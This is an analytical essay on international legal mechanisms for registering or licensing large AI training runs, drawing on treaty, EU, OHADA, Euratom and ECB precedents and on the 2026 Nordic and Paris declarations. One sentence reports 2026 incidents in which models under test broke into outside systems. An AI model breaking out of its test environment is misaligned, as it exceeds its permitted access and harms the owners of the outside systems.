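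The main difficulty with a full treaty is changing the threshold. An amendment is in effect another treaty, and under the Vienna Convention's default rule it binds only the parties that accept it. If the group decided to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended for the EU, A and B might accept within a year while C and D took three. For the two years in between, developers would have to register the example run in C and D but not in A and B. The treaty could instead keep the old threshold everywhere until all the parties had accepted the new one. That would preserve a common rule but leave 10^25 in force for three years, during which the largest runs would grow between 64- and 125-fold. A full treaty is therefore much better suited to the duty to register, which should rarely change, than to the threshold.

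### Framework conventions and protocols

In a framework convention, states accept general aims and set up regular meetings. They add specific duties later, in protocols that each state ratifies separately. The ozone agreements are the best-known success. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limits particular chemicals, in 1987. The protocol took effect in January 1989. The climate agreements took longer. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005.

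The five states' convention might contain a general promise to oversee large training runs and exchange information about them, while a protocol would contain the register and the threshold. This form would make it easier for E to join, since it could accept the convention and attend the meetings without accepting the protocol. If E ratifies neither, A, B, C and D get the same register that a full treaty would have given them, but later, because each of them has to ratify twice.

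The main AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, takes this form. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and a waiting period of about three months. It was not in force at the end of 2025, though ratifications during 2026 may have changed that. The convention places no duty on training runs, and it has no compute threshold and no rule on registration, notification or licensing.

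The convention also would not cover most training runs, because they happen before release. It requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, through measures such as risk assessment, transparency and remedies for people whom a system has harmed. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The incidents of 2026, in which models under test broke into outside systems, might fall within that exception.

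A protocol could still add a register, and the convention's Conference of the Parties is responsible for considering additions. But the drafters would first have to extend the scope to cover training. Amending the convention itself would be harder, since every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. Leaving is much easier, since a party needs to give only about three months' notice.

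Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* includes the convention in a patchwork of texts with limited scope, exclusivity, a lack of enforcement or some combination of these. The criticism of limited scope is correct for training runs. The criticism of enforcement is mostly fair, since the convention relies on periodic reports to the Conference of the Parties and on national oversight bodies, with no fines or other sanctions for a party that does not meet its obligations.

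### Annexes that change unless members object

Shipping treaties solved much of the amendment problem fifty years ago. Under the 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), an amendment needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. Few states opposed them, but most never replied.

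Under the 1974 version, amendments to most of the technical annex no longer need governments' express acceptance. Governments adopt an amendment through the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, and set a date at least one year ahead. The amendment counts as accepted on that date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. It takes effect six months later. Lawyers call this procedure tacit acceptance.

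If four states set up a register on these terms, the treaty would contain the duty to register and its annex would contain the compute threshold. States A, B, C and D could replace the 10^25 threshold in about 18 months. Two objections would block the change, but one would not, because one state is only a quarter of the parties. State E, as a non-party, would have no vote and no right to object, so its absence could not slow an update.

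Eighteen months is still a long time in AI development. The largest runs would grow eight- to elevenfold in that time, and better algorithms would let developers achieve more below the old threshold. A small group could shorten the periods because it would have fewer governments to consult than the International Maritime Organization does.

The SOLAS procedure also allows different rules to coexist, because an amendment does not bind a party that objected to it. If D objects to a lower threshold, it keeps the old one, and runs between the two thresholds need an entry in A, B and C but not in D. The Montreal Protocol avoids this for chemicals it already covers. If its parties fail to reach consensus, they can tighten a limit by a two-thirds vote, and the new limit binds all of them, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Among four states, three votes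 would be enough. A party that will not accept the new limit has to leave the agreement.

Parliaments have reason to dislike this arrangement, since ministers or officials could extend a legal duty to new companies without a vote in parliament. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this by letting its members tighten limits on listed chemicals by vote but requiring an ordinary amendment to add a new chemical. A treaty on training runs could similarly let members vote to move the threshold between, say, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, but require fresh ratification for a threshold outside that range or a change from registration to licensing. Of all the binding forms, a treaty with such an annex fits a compute threshold best, though no AI treaty has one yet.

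### Mutual recognition agreements

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each state keeps its own register and treats an entry in another member's register as if it were in its own. A developer that trains a model in one member state and sells it in three others registers once instead of four times. Each state's law must already require registration, because the agreement does not create that duty.

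That dependence causes trouble when national rules differ. If B requires registration only from 10^26 FLOP, a developer that completes the example run there has no entry in B's register, so A has nothing to recognise and must either require its own filing or leave the run unregistered. The members therefore need to agree on a common minimum, including the counting rules, before recognition is very useful. E has no register, so developers based there would have to file in one of the other four states if those states' laws covered their models.

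Mutual recognition can be slow to put into practice. The agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in December 1998 and covered several kinds of product, including medicines, but their regulators did not begin to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories until November 2017, after years of checking how the other side worked. A register of training runs would need less trust than factory inspections do, because its entries would record facts, not judgements about safety. Recognising licences would raise the same difficulty as recognising inspections, because one country would have to accept another's judgement on whether a run was safe enough to start.

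Such agreements usually have a joint committee that can update their annexes, and either side can leave with a few months' notice. No known agreement of this type covers training runs. If one did, its committee could list which registers count but could not change the threshold in any member's law.

### Model laws, guides and strategies

A model law is a draft statute that parliaments can copy, adapt or ignore. States do not ratify it. It can spread widely when legislators want ready-made wording. More than eighty states have legislation based at least partly on the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 1996.

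National versions of a model law tend to differ. State A might enact the 10^25 rule unchanged, B might raise it to 10^26, C might exempt companies with low revenue, and D might never schedule a debate. The example run would then have to be registered in A, perhaps in C, and nowhere else. To change the threshold, the drafting body would adopt a new text and each parliament would decide whether to enact it, unless its law let a minister set the threshold. Any state can leave by repealing its own statute.

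The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, made up of delegations from the national parliaments of former Soviet republics, adopted a model law on artificial intelligence technologies in April 2025. The assembly's model laws are recommendations, so they place no duties on developers until a national parliament enacts them. This one has no known compute threshold or requirement to register training runs.

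South-East Asian governments have chosen still softer guidance. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary and advise organisations on matters such as internal governance, human oversight and testing. They also make recommendations to governments, but neither imposes duties concerning training runs. ASEAN could publish a new edition recommending a register within months, but a company that ignored the recommendation would face no penalty unless a member state had put it into law.

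The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, encourages member states to write national strategies, build skills and infrastructure, and develop rules for AI between 2025 and 2030. It imposes no duty on training runs, but it could help states prepare one by giving them a common vocabulary and more trained officials. African governments also have a practical reason to begin with a document that does not need ratification, because they waited nine years for the Malabo convention to take effect.

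### Memoranda between authorities

In a memorandum, the agencies that will handle licensing or registration agree on how to do it. Their heads can usually sign without a vote in parliament, and the text can take effect the same day. A memorandum cannot give an agency powers it lacks under national law, such as the right to demand a registration.

A text's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had not intended to make one. Agencies that want a non-binding text therefore state in it that it is non-binding, and they prefer "will" to "shall".

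This is the first form in which E can take part to some extent despite failing to ratify. The authorities of A, B, C and D can run their registers under national law and agree on a common entry form, common counting rules and a procedure for exchanging entries. E's authority can also sign, pass on whatever developers choose to tell it and warn the others about large new clusters. But it cannot compel anyone in E to register, and the other four may have to withhold confidential entries from it.

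Members can change the threshold at a committee meeting if their national laws let the authorities set the number. Otherwise each government still has to change its own rules, as happens under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states on export controls. The Wassenaar control list includes a performance limit for computers, based on speed rather than the total computation of a run. It becomes outdated as quickly as a compute threshold does, and members have raised it several times as ordinary machines became faster. They agree changes by consensus, normally once a year, so a single member can block an update, which no single party could do under the SOLAS or Montreal procedures.

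AI authorities already cooperate in this way. The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum on joint testing of advanced models in April 2024. An international network of such bodies followed later that year and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither creates any duties concerning training runs. The network could still agree on a method for counting FLOP, which states would need for almost every other form of agreement.

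### The political declarations of 2026

A political declaration needs only the consent of the leaders who endorse it. E's prime minister could sign at the same time as the other four leaders, and all five states would appear equally committed. But the declaration would not require developers in any of the five states to register anything.

Norway and Finland launched the first of two prominent declarations on 21 September 2026. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories at launch: 21 leaders from 20 states, including two from Finland, and the President of the European Commission. Other leaders can still sign it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

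The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call contains no duty on training runs, and it recommends mandatory testing without legally requiring it.

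A capability threshold would also work differently from the 10^25 rule, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The proposed institution would therefore usually convene states after a dangerous capability had appeared, and a register of planned runs could give it earlier warning. The call comes closest to a regional register where it invites regional organisations to develop common standards without waiting for the UN.

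Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency is based on a treaty, and its inspectors work under binding agreements with states. An equivalent for AI would require many years of negotiation, probably without the United States, one of the two countries that matter most. On the day Canada joined the statement at the UN General Assembly, President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

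Canada has a further proposal. Karadeglija reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and that the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his counterparts. No known charter sets out the board's members, powers or any threshold. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries set up that board in 2009. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its members commit to applying agreed financial standards and reviewing one another's progress. If Carney has the same design in mind, the new board could recommend a common compute threshold and publish which members had adopted it, but it could not impose one.

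The second declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security, followed on 9 November 2026. Unusually, companies signed it alongside governments. It is separate from the declaration of the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and which dealt mostly with access, energy and jobs.

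Official lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, and includes a note that the statement is being updated.

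The Dutch list is later than the Canadian page, so the three extra governments may have signed after that page appeared. But the nine states on the Dutch list are exactly those that ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) places at the meeting, with France as host, so the list may include governments that attended without signing. Six governments certainly signed, and the other three probably did. A treaty avoids this confusion because one government or organisation, the depositary, keeps the official record of who has joined.

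The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) both include verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The omission would be serious in a treaty, because a register depends on someone being able to check its entries, but it has no legal consequence in a declaration.

None of the versions contains a compute threshold or a duty to register, notify or obtain a licence for a training run. In the nearest provision in the Dutch text, developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". These mechanisms could matter a great deal during a run that goes wrong, but they would not alert any authority that a run was taking place.

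The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise across a model's whole life. If A, B, C and D made registration one of those standards, the companies would already have promised to follow it. The promise would add little in those four states, where the law would bind the companies anyway. It might help in E, where a signatory company could choose to register a run that the law did not cover. Such voluntary entries would leave large gaps, since Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The governments of the United States and China had not signed either, although ABC Color reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

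### Whether non-binding texts can harden

The Paris call drew criticism almost at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents, but argued that without regulators to follow up, the commitments will fail as earlier voluntary ones did.

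Defenders of such texts argue that they are quick and that a voluntary practice can later become law. The events of autumn 2026 support the claim about speed. Seven weeks after the Nordic leaders asked companies to accept independent evaluation, nine or ten companies signed a promise to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That qualification leaves much of the decision to the companies, and the episode does not show that the promise will become law.

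The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, a much older agreement unrelated to the AI call, gives better evidence on both claims. After the tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled its cargo of oil, European governments came under pressure to keep unsafe ships out of their waters. The maritime authorities of fourteen states signed the memorandum in January 1982, and it took effect that July. Each authority agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. The authorities shared their results through a common database and tried not to repeat other members' recent inspections.

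The memorandum was not a treaty, and no court could enforce the 25% target. But port authorities could already detain a dangerous ship until its owner repaired it, under SOLAS, other binding conventions and national law. The memorandum coordinated how they used these powers.

Thirteen years later, in 1995, an EU directive turned the 25% inspection target into a legal duty, which member states had to apply from the middle of 1996. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that France had inspected too few ships in 1999 and 2000. Under the memorandum alone, the other authorities could have complained about the French figures but could not have taken France to court. In 2009 the EU replaced the fixed quota with a system that concentrates inspections on the riskiest ships, and the members of the memorandum adopted the same approach.

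The case supports the defenders' claims that a non-binding agreement can take effect quickly and later become binding law. The authorities were inspecting ships under common rules within six months of signing, and when the EU legislated it could draw on more than a decade of practice. The case also supports the critics, because a state could miss the target without legal consequences until the directive applied. EU directives do not bind Canada, which also belongs to the memorandum. Most of the other members came under the new duty because they belonged to the EU, which could legislate for them.

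Martin-Bariteau's criticism applies more strongly to the Paris call than it would have to the memorandum. Finland, France and the Netherlands already apply the EU's duty to notify the Commission of large models, but most of the other governments on the Dutch list have no comparable power over training runs that a joint text could coordinate. The memorandum also had a committee and a permanent secretariat to follow up on the figures, whereas the Paris call names nobody to do so.

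Thirteen years would also be far too long to wait for a binding register. The five states could avoid much of the delay by legislating first. A, B, C and D could each pass a short law that required registration and let an authority set the threshold. A memorandum could then supply the common form and counting rules within months, and E's authority could take part as far as E's law allowed. A treaty with an adjustable annex could follow once the registers had worked for a year or two. Until the treaty was in force, any of the four could repeal its law without breaching an international obligation.

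## Rules that bind developers directly and rules that harmonise national laws

States that agree to make developers register large training runs can create that duty in two ways. The agreed rule can apply directly as law in each state, so that developers must obey it as they would a national statute, or the agreement can require each state to pass its own law containing the duty. In either case, the states must also decide whether one body will enforce the duty for the whole group or each state's authority will enforce it at home.

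Whether a region adopts a common law and whether it creates a common regulator are separate choices, although public debate often treats them as one. All four combinations of common or national laws with common or national regulators already exist in other fields.

| | A common body enforces | National bodies enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The common rule is itself law in each state | Nuclear safeguards under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community | Uniform acts of OHADA, the African business-law organisation |
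| Each state passes its own law to a common standard | The European Central Bank's supervision of large banks under national laws that carry out EU directives | The EU's Working Time Directive |

Real systems are less tidy than the table. OHADA's members share a court of final appeal, and the European Central Bank (ECB) also applies EU rules that are law in every member state. The EU's working time directive is the simplest case. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each member state writes the laws that apply them. National inspectors and courts then enforce those laws on employers.

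### How a common rule becomes law inside a state

A rule is directly applicable if it is law inside each member state without a national act to implement it. It has direct effect if a person or company can rely on it in a national court. Most directly applicable rules also have direct effect, but a court cannot apply one that is too vague. A duty to register any run above 10^25 FLOP before it begins is precise enough, but a duty to "take appropriate care with large runs" probably is not.

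The European Court of Justice established direct effect in 1963. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, had imported a chemical from West Germany and challenged an increase in the customs duty, arguing that it broke the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. Several governments replied that the treaty created obligations only between states. The court disagreed and let the company rely on the treaty before a Dutch tribunal. Maastricht University's *Van Gend en Loos case* explains that companies and citizens can use such rights without waiting for a national legislature to write them into law. Similarly, if a common authority had licensed a training run, the developer could rely on the licence in court against a national official who tried to stop the run.

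Outside EU law, whether an agreement binds developers directly depends on each state's constitution. In monist states, such as the Netherlands, a treaty provision that is precise enough to bind people becomes domestic law once the state has ratified and published the treaty. In dualist states, such as the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change people's rights or duties until parliament passes a statute. The United States has a mixed system. Its courts apply some treaties directly and others only after Congress has legislated.

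Suppose states A, B, C and D have ratified the treaty on a register, and that A and B are monist while C and D are dualist. If C's parliament never passes the statute implementing the treaty, C breaches its obligation to the other states, but developers in C have no duty to register. Careful governments avoid this by getting the statute passed before they ratify, as the British government usually does. Even A and B would probably need national laws to name the registrar and set the fines.

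The EU uses both methods. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, published on EUR-Lex, a regulation is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states, while a directive binds each state to a result but leaves it the choice of form and methods. DNB, the Dutch central bank, notes that states may not convert a regulation into national law, so the text is the same everywhere, but must convert a directive by a deadline (transposition). The AI Act is a regulation, so its duty to notify the Commission of large models applied to developers directly, without 27 national statutes.

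A European directive cannot by itself create or increase anyone's criminal liability, even after the deadline for transposing it has passed. The Court of Justice held this in 1987 in the case of a Dutch café that sold carbonated tap water as mineral water. Prosecutors had relied partly on a directive that the Netherlands had not transposed by the deadline. If a state failed to transpose a directive on training runs, its prosecutors would likewise have no case against a developer that trained without registering.

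Directives also differ in how much freedom they leave states. Under minimum harmonisation, states may go further than the common standard but may not fall short of it. For example, states may give workers more rest than the Working Time Directive requires. Under full harmonisation, states may not depart from the standard in either direction. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices is an example, so in 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep its stricter general ban on selling products in bundles.

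If the common minimum were to register training runs from 10^25 FLOP, state A could start at 10^24 or require a licence. At the lower threshold, a developer training with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to register in A and nowhere else. Full harmonisation would prevent this difference, but it would also stop A from responding to a danger that the other states had not yet recognised.

### OHADA's uniform acts

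A regional body can make directly binding rules without the EU's institutions or wealth. OHADA, the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa, began with a treaty among 14 states in 1993 and now has 17 members, according to JD Supra's *Reforms to OHADA commercial law*. Despite the word "harmonisation" in its name, its main laws, the uniform acts, apply directly in every member state.

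Ministers from the member states adopt each act. Under the treaty text that OHADA (2016) published in English, at least two thirds of the states must be represented and the vote must be unanimous, though abstentions do not block the act. The 2008 revision, also published by OHADA, gives the organisation's secretariat 60 days to publish the act, which normally takes effect 90 days after publication. The act then overrides any contrary national law, earlier or later.

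If states A to D used this procedure, a new compute threshold could apply within 150 days of the vote, compared with about 18 months under the shipping convention's procedure. The compute used in the largest training runs would almost double in those 150 days. But a single vote against would block the change.

National courts apply the uniform acts, and a common court in Abidjan hears the final appeals, which discourages courts in the 17 member states from interpreting the acts differently. OHADA's business register has a similar structure. A company files with a local court registry, a national file collects the local entries, and a regional file at the common court collects the national ones. A group could organise a register of training runs in the same way, so that developers deal with local officials and every member can consult a single record.

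Criminal penalties are the weak point of a uniform act, because the act can define an offence but each state must set the punishment. Senegal did so in 1998 and Cameroon in 2003, while other members took longer. Until a state acted, a company director could commit the offence there without facing the penalty that the act relied on states to set. A directly applicable duty to register training runs would have the same gap unless the agreement set the fines itself or gave members a deadline for setting them.

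### Euratom safeguards

Euratom's founding treaty of 1957 places duties on nuclear operators themselves and gives a common body the power to check them, so that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The safeguards chapter of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) applies to anyone who sets up or operates an installation that produces or uses such material. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure.

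The operator of a major new installation sends the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Commission's inspectors send their first observations or ask for more information within six months of a declaration.

The Commission then writes rules for that installation, after consulting the operator and the member state. The rules specify where the operator must measure material, what surveillance applies and which changes the operator must declare in advance. Once material arrives, the operator reports changes in its stock every month. It also counts the material physically present, normally once a year, and accounts for any difference from its records.

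Inspectors may enter at any time, as far as the checks require. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before each visit. National officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

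Sanctions range from a warning to the removal of nuclear material and include placing a company under outside administration for up to four months. The Commission used that power in 1990 against a fuel plant in Lingen, Germany, that had sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake.

Most of this is registration followed by inspection. The Commission approves the techniques for chemically processing irradiated material, but national authorities decide whether an operator may build and run a plant. A regional group could therefore give a common body direct powers to inspect AI developers while leaving any licensing to its members.

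The staged declarations would suit AI clusters. A developer could declare a cluster at the design stage, agree specific rules for it with the common body, and then file a short entry for each run. Applying the 200-day period to every run would make little sense, since the example run takes only 49 days. Monthly reports alone would also be too infrequent, because a developer might send only one before training ended.

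Nuclear accounting itself is harder to apply to AI training. Uranium stays in the plant or leaves it in a container, so an inspector can compare the stock with the plant's records. Computation leaves no stock to measure, so an inspector who arrives after a training run can count the chips but needs records to learn what the developer did with them.

The defence exemption is also harder to apply to AI models than to uranium. Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that operators are specially processing for defence, and special procedures apply to French installations that may serve both civil and military needs. Officials can often separate uranium meant for weapons from uranium meant for power stations, but a single general-purpose model can serve an army and millions of civilian customers at once. If any military use exempted a run, governments could remove many of the largest runs from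 the register.

A state that leaves such a system loses the system's inspectors as well as its rules. When the United Kingdom left Euratom in 2020, it replaced Euratom's safeguards with a national statute and a national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency still visit under a separate agreement. ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025* (2025) records 31 of their inspections, at four facilities on two sites. A state that refused direct rules on training runs could similarly pass its own law and agree to admit outside inspectors.

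### Bank licences and the European Central Bank

Euratom's inspectors mainly check what operators declare, whereas the European Central Bank (ECB) both supervises banks and decides which ones may operate. EU governments gave the ECB this task after the euro crisis, in a 2013 regulation that applies to the euro area, which now has 21 members. The ECB's *Guide to assessments of licence applications* (2019) explains that only the ECB can grant a banking licence there, whether the bank is large or small.

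An application nevertheless begins with the national authority. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, that authority checks whether the bank meets the conditions in national law and rejects the application if it does not. Otherwise, it sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence. The ECB then has ten working days to object and can extend that period once by another ten. It may object only if the bank does not meet the conditions in EU law, and it must give its reasons in writing. If it does not object in time, it has legally adopted the draft.

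If the common body does not respond by its deadline, an application that a national authority has already approved is allowed, whereas a lack of response blocks a run under the treaty proposal that requires both American and Chinese signatures. For the example run, a two-week check by the common body would extend the 60-day national review to 74 days, or to 88 days if the body extended its deadline.

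A licensed bank's supervisor depends largely on the bank's size. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets. It also supervises banks with at least €5 billion in assets if those assets exceed 20% of their country's economic output, and normally the three most significant banks in each country. National authorities supervise the rest under ECB guidelines. According to the ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025), it would directly supervise 112 banking groups from January 2026, about 5% of the total, but not the other 2,139 smaller institutions.

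The ECB can also take over a bank below these thresholds when consistent supervision requires it. It did so with RBS Holdings in the Netherlands and Revolut's European holding company in Lithuania before they grew large enough to qualify by size. The Commission can similarly designate an AI model below 10^25 FLOP, so both systems rely on a numerical threshold in most cases but let officials make exceptions.

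A bank above the threshold is less likely to avoid EU-level supervision. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German state development bank, argued that national supervision was enough for such a low-risk institution. The EU's General Court dismissed its action in 2017, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its appeal in 2019. A developer that asked for national supervision because its model was unusually safe could face a similar dispute.

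The ECB also works with harmonised laws. Where banking rules are in directives, it applies the national laws that transpose them, so its staff have to know many versions of the same rule. The ECB can fine a bank up to 10% of annual turnover or twice the profit from the breach for violating a directly applicable EU act, but if the bank breaches a national law that transposes a directive, the ECB has to ask the national authority to open proceedings. A common AI authority would need directly binding rules if its members wanted it to punish developers without that extra step.

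EU states outside the euro can join the ECB's system of banking supervision through "close cooperation". The state first passes a law obliging its own bank supervisor to carry out the ECB's instructions, so the ECB doesn't give orders to the banks directly. After three years the state may ask to leave, and it must then wait another three years before rejoining. Bulgaria and Croatia joined this way in 2020, before they adopted the euro. A group with a common register of training runs could offer the same terms to a state whose constitution or politics ruled out direct orders from a foreign body.

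The division of work by size is the most useful feature for AI. A common body could examine the few largest training runs while national authorities handled registrations of smaller ones. The size threshold would need revising far more often than the €30 billion one for banks, which has lasted since 2013 because banks grow slowly compared with training runs.

A bank licence is also a poor model for deciding whether a particular training run may start. It lets a company operate for years while supervisors can watch its capital and lending, whereas a run ends within weeks. Accountants can measure whether a bank meets its capital requirements, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether an unfinished model will be safe. A certificate for the developer, with separate entries for individual runs, would be a closer counterpart to a bank licence.

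### Arguments over direct rules

Direct rules give developers one text to follow and one date to prepare for. They also prevent national legislatures from weakening the duty when they write it into national law. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 10% for post-training, for a total of 1.045 × 10^25. If state C's statute omitted post-training, the run would be above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in A, B and D but below it in C. A directly applicable counting rule would prevent C from making that change, whether deliberately or by mistake.

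Rules that bind developers directly are rarely completely uniform. An EU regulation can leave choices to member states. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, lets each country set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to online services without a parent. Some national authorities may also enforce the same rules more actively than others, as the record of data-protection authorities suggests. Direct rules can also be slow to make. The AI Act took more than three years to move from proposal to law because governments and the European Parliament had to settle the details first.

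Rules that bind developers directly raise objections about sovereignty. When an EU regulation is adopted by majority vote, it can bind companies in a state whose government opposed it, and that state's parliament cannot override it with a later statute. Some constitutions make it difficult to transfer parliament's powers to an international body. Norway's requires the approval of three quarters of parliament. Opt-outs are one answer, and EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* notes that some regulations do not apply in every member state. But an opt-out for a state with large computing clusters would remove much of the benefit of a common register.

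Democratic control varies between the precedents. OHADA's ministers adopt uniform acts without a vote in each national parliament, although those acts override national statutes. The ECB reports every year to the European Parliament and sends the report to national parliaments, which can put written questions to it. Companies have a right to be heard before the ECB makes a decision and can ask an internal board to review it. These procedures expose mistakes but do not let a national parliament reverse a decision. Legislators should therefore write the criteria that a common authority applies to training runs, particularly if it could refuse a run outright.

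National security is harder to accommodate. The EU's treaties leave it to each member state, and governments exempted military activity even from Euratom's strong inspection system. A filing for a large AI run could reveal a cluster's location, its security measures and the developer's work for intelligence agencies. A government might refuse to share those details with officials from other member states. It could let its own nationals handle the sensitive parts of a file, but the common body would then have to trust information it could not check.

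EU law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers but not the power to make broad political choices. In 2014 the court upheld an EU agency's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) because the law set precise conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions.

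On this reasoning, an EU agency could probably check whether a developer had isolated its test systems and protected its model from theft. A court would be much more likely to strike down a general power to decide which runs posed an acceptable risk to society. The AI Office largely avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The EU's founding treaties provide for the powers of Euratom's inspectors and the ECB's supervisors. A new group of states would have to write similar powers into its own agreement.

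### The case for harmonisation

Harmonisation places fewer demands on national constitutions than rules that bind developers directly. Each state can put the duty in a statute that fits its own courts, penalties and regulators. C might give the register to its telecommunications authority, and D to the institute that already tests AI models. The group can begin without a common inspectorate.

It also leaves room to experiment, which is attractive when nobody has run a licensing system for training. A could require notice 30 days before a run, B could require it only when the run started, and the two authorities could compare what they learned. But they would have few cases to compare. If the group covers only the ten to twenty most advanced models in the world, a single member may see one covered run in a year or none. The members would learn very little unless they collected the same information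 about each run. A dangerous failure in the least careful state could also harm people in the others, who had not agreed to its experiment.

The most predictable problem with harmonising national laws is delay. EU states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity. Six weeks later, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not fully transposing it. If states had two years to transpose a rule on training runs, the largest runs would grow 16- to 25-fold before the deadline, and the rule's threshold might need changing before the law had applied anywhere.

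States that meet the deadline can still pass different laws. Some omit part of the count, as C did with post-training in the example, while others add duties. Minimum harmonisation permits these additions, and they can be useful. If A adds a sensible security requirement, its neighbours also benefit from the lower risk of theft. But if each state adds a different form, audit and waiting period, a developer must comply with four systems that have little in common except a threshold.

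The EU can take a state to court for transposing a directive late or incorrectly. Most regional groups have no comparable court, so they should be more cautious than the EU about relying on harmonisation. A reasonable division would put the duty to register, the threshold and the method of counting in directly applicable rules, because differences in counting can change whether a run is covered. It would leave procedures and most criminal penalties to national law, since small differences between procedures are only an inconvenience.

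### Convergence without an agreement

States sometimes arrive at similar laws by copying one another. In July 2026 Illinois joined California and New York in regulating the developers of very large models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that California's law was a model for the Illinois one, which uses the same compute threshold as the other two. President Biden's order, which is no longer in force, used that threshold first.

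When states copy each other's laws, developers get some of the benefits of a common rule. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws, according to Mondaq. The laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so a large company has reason to adopt one set of practices for all three.

The state laws are more alike in their definitions than in the duties they impose. For example, Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, while California and New York do not. Although legislators have copied from one another's laws, US and European thresholds still differ.

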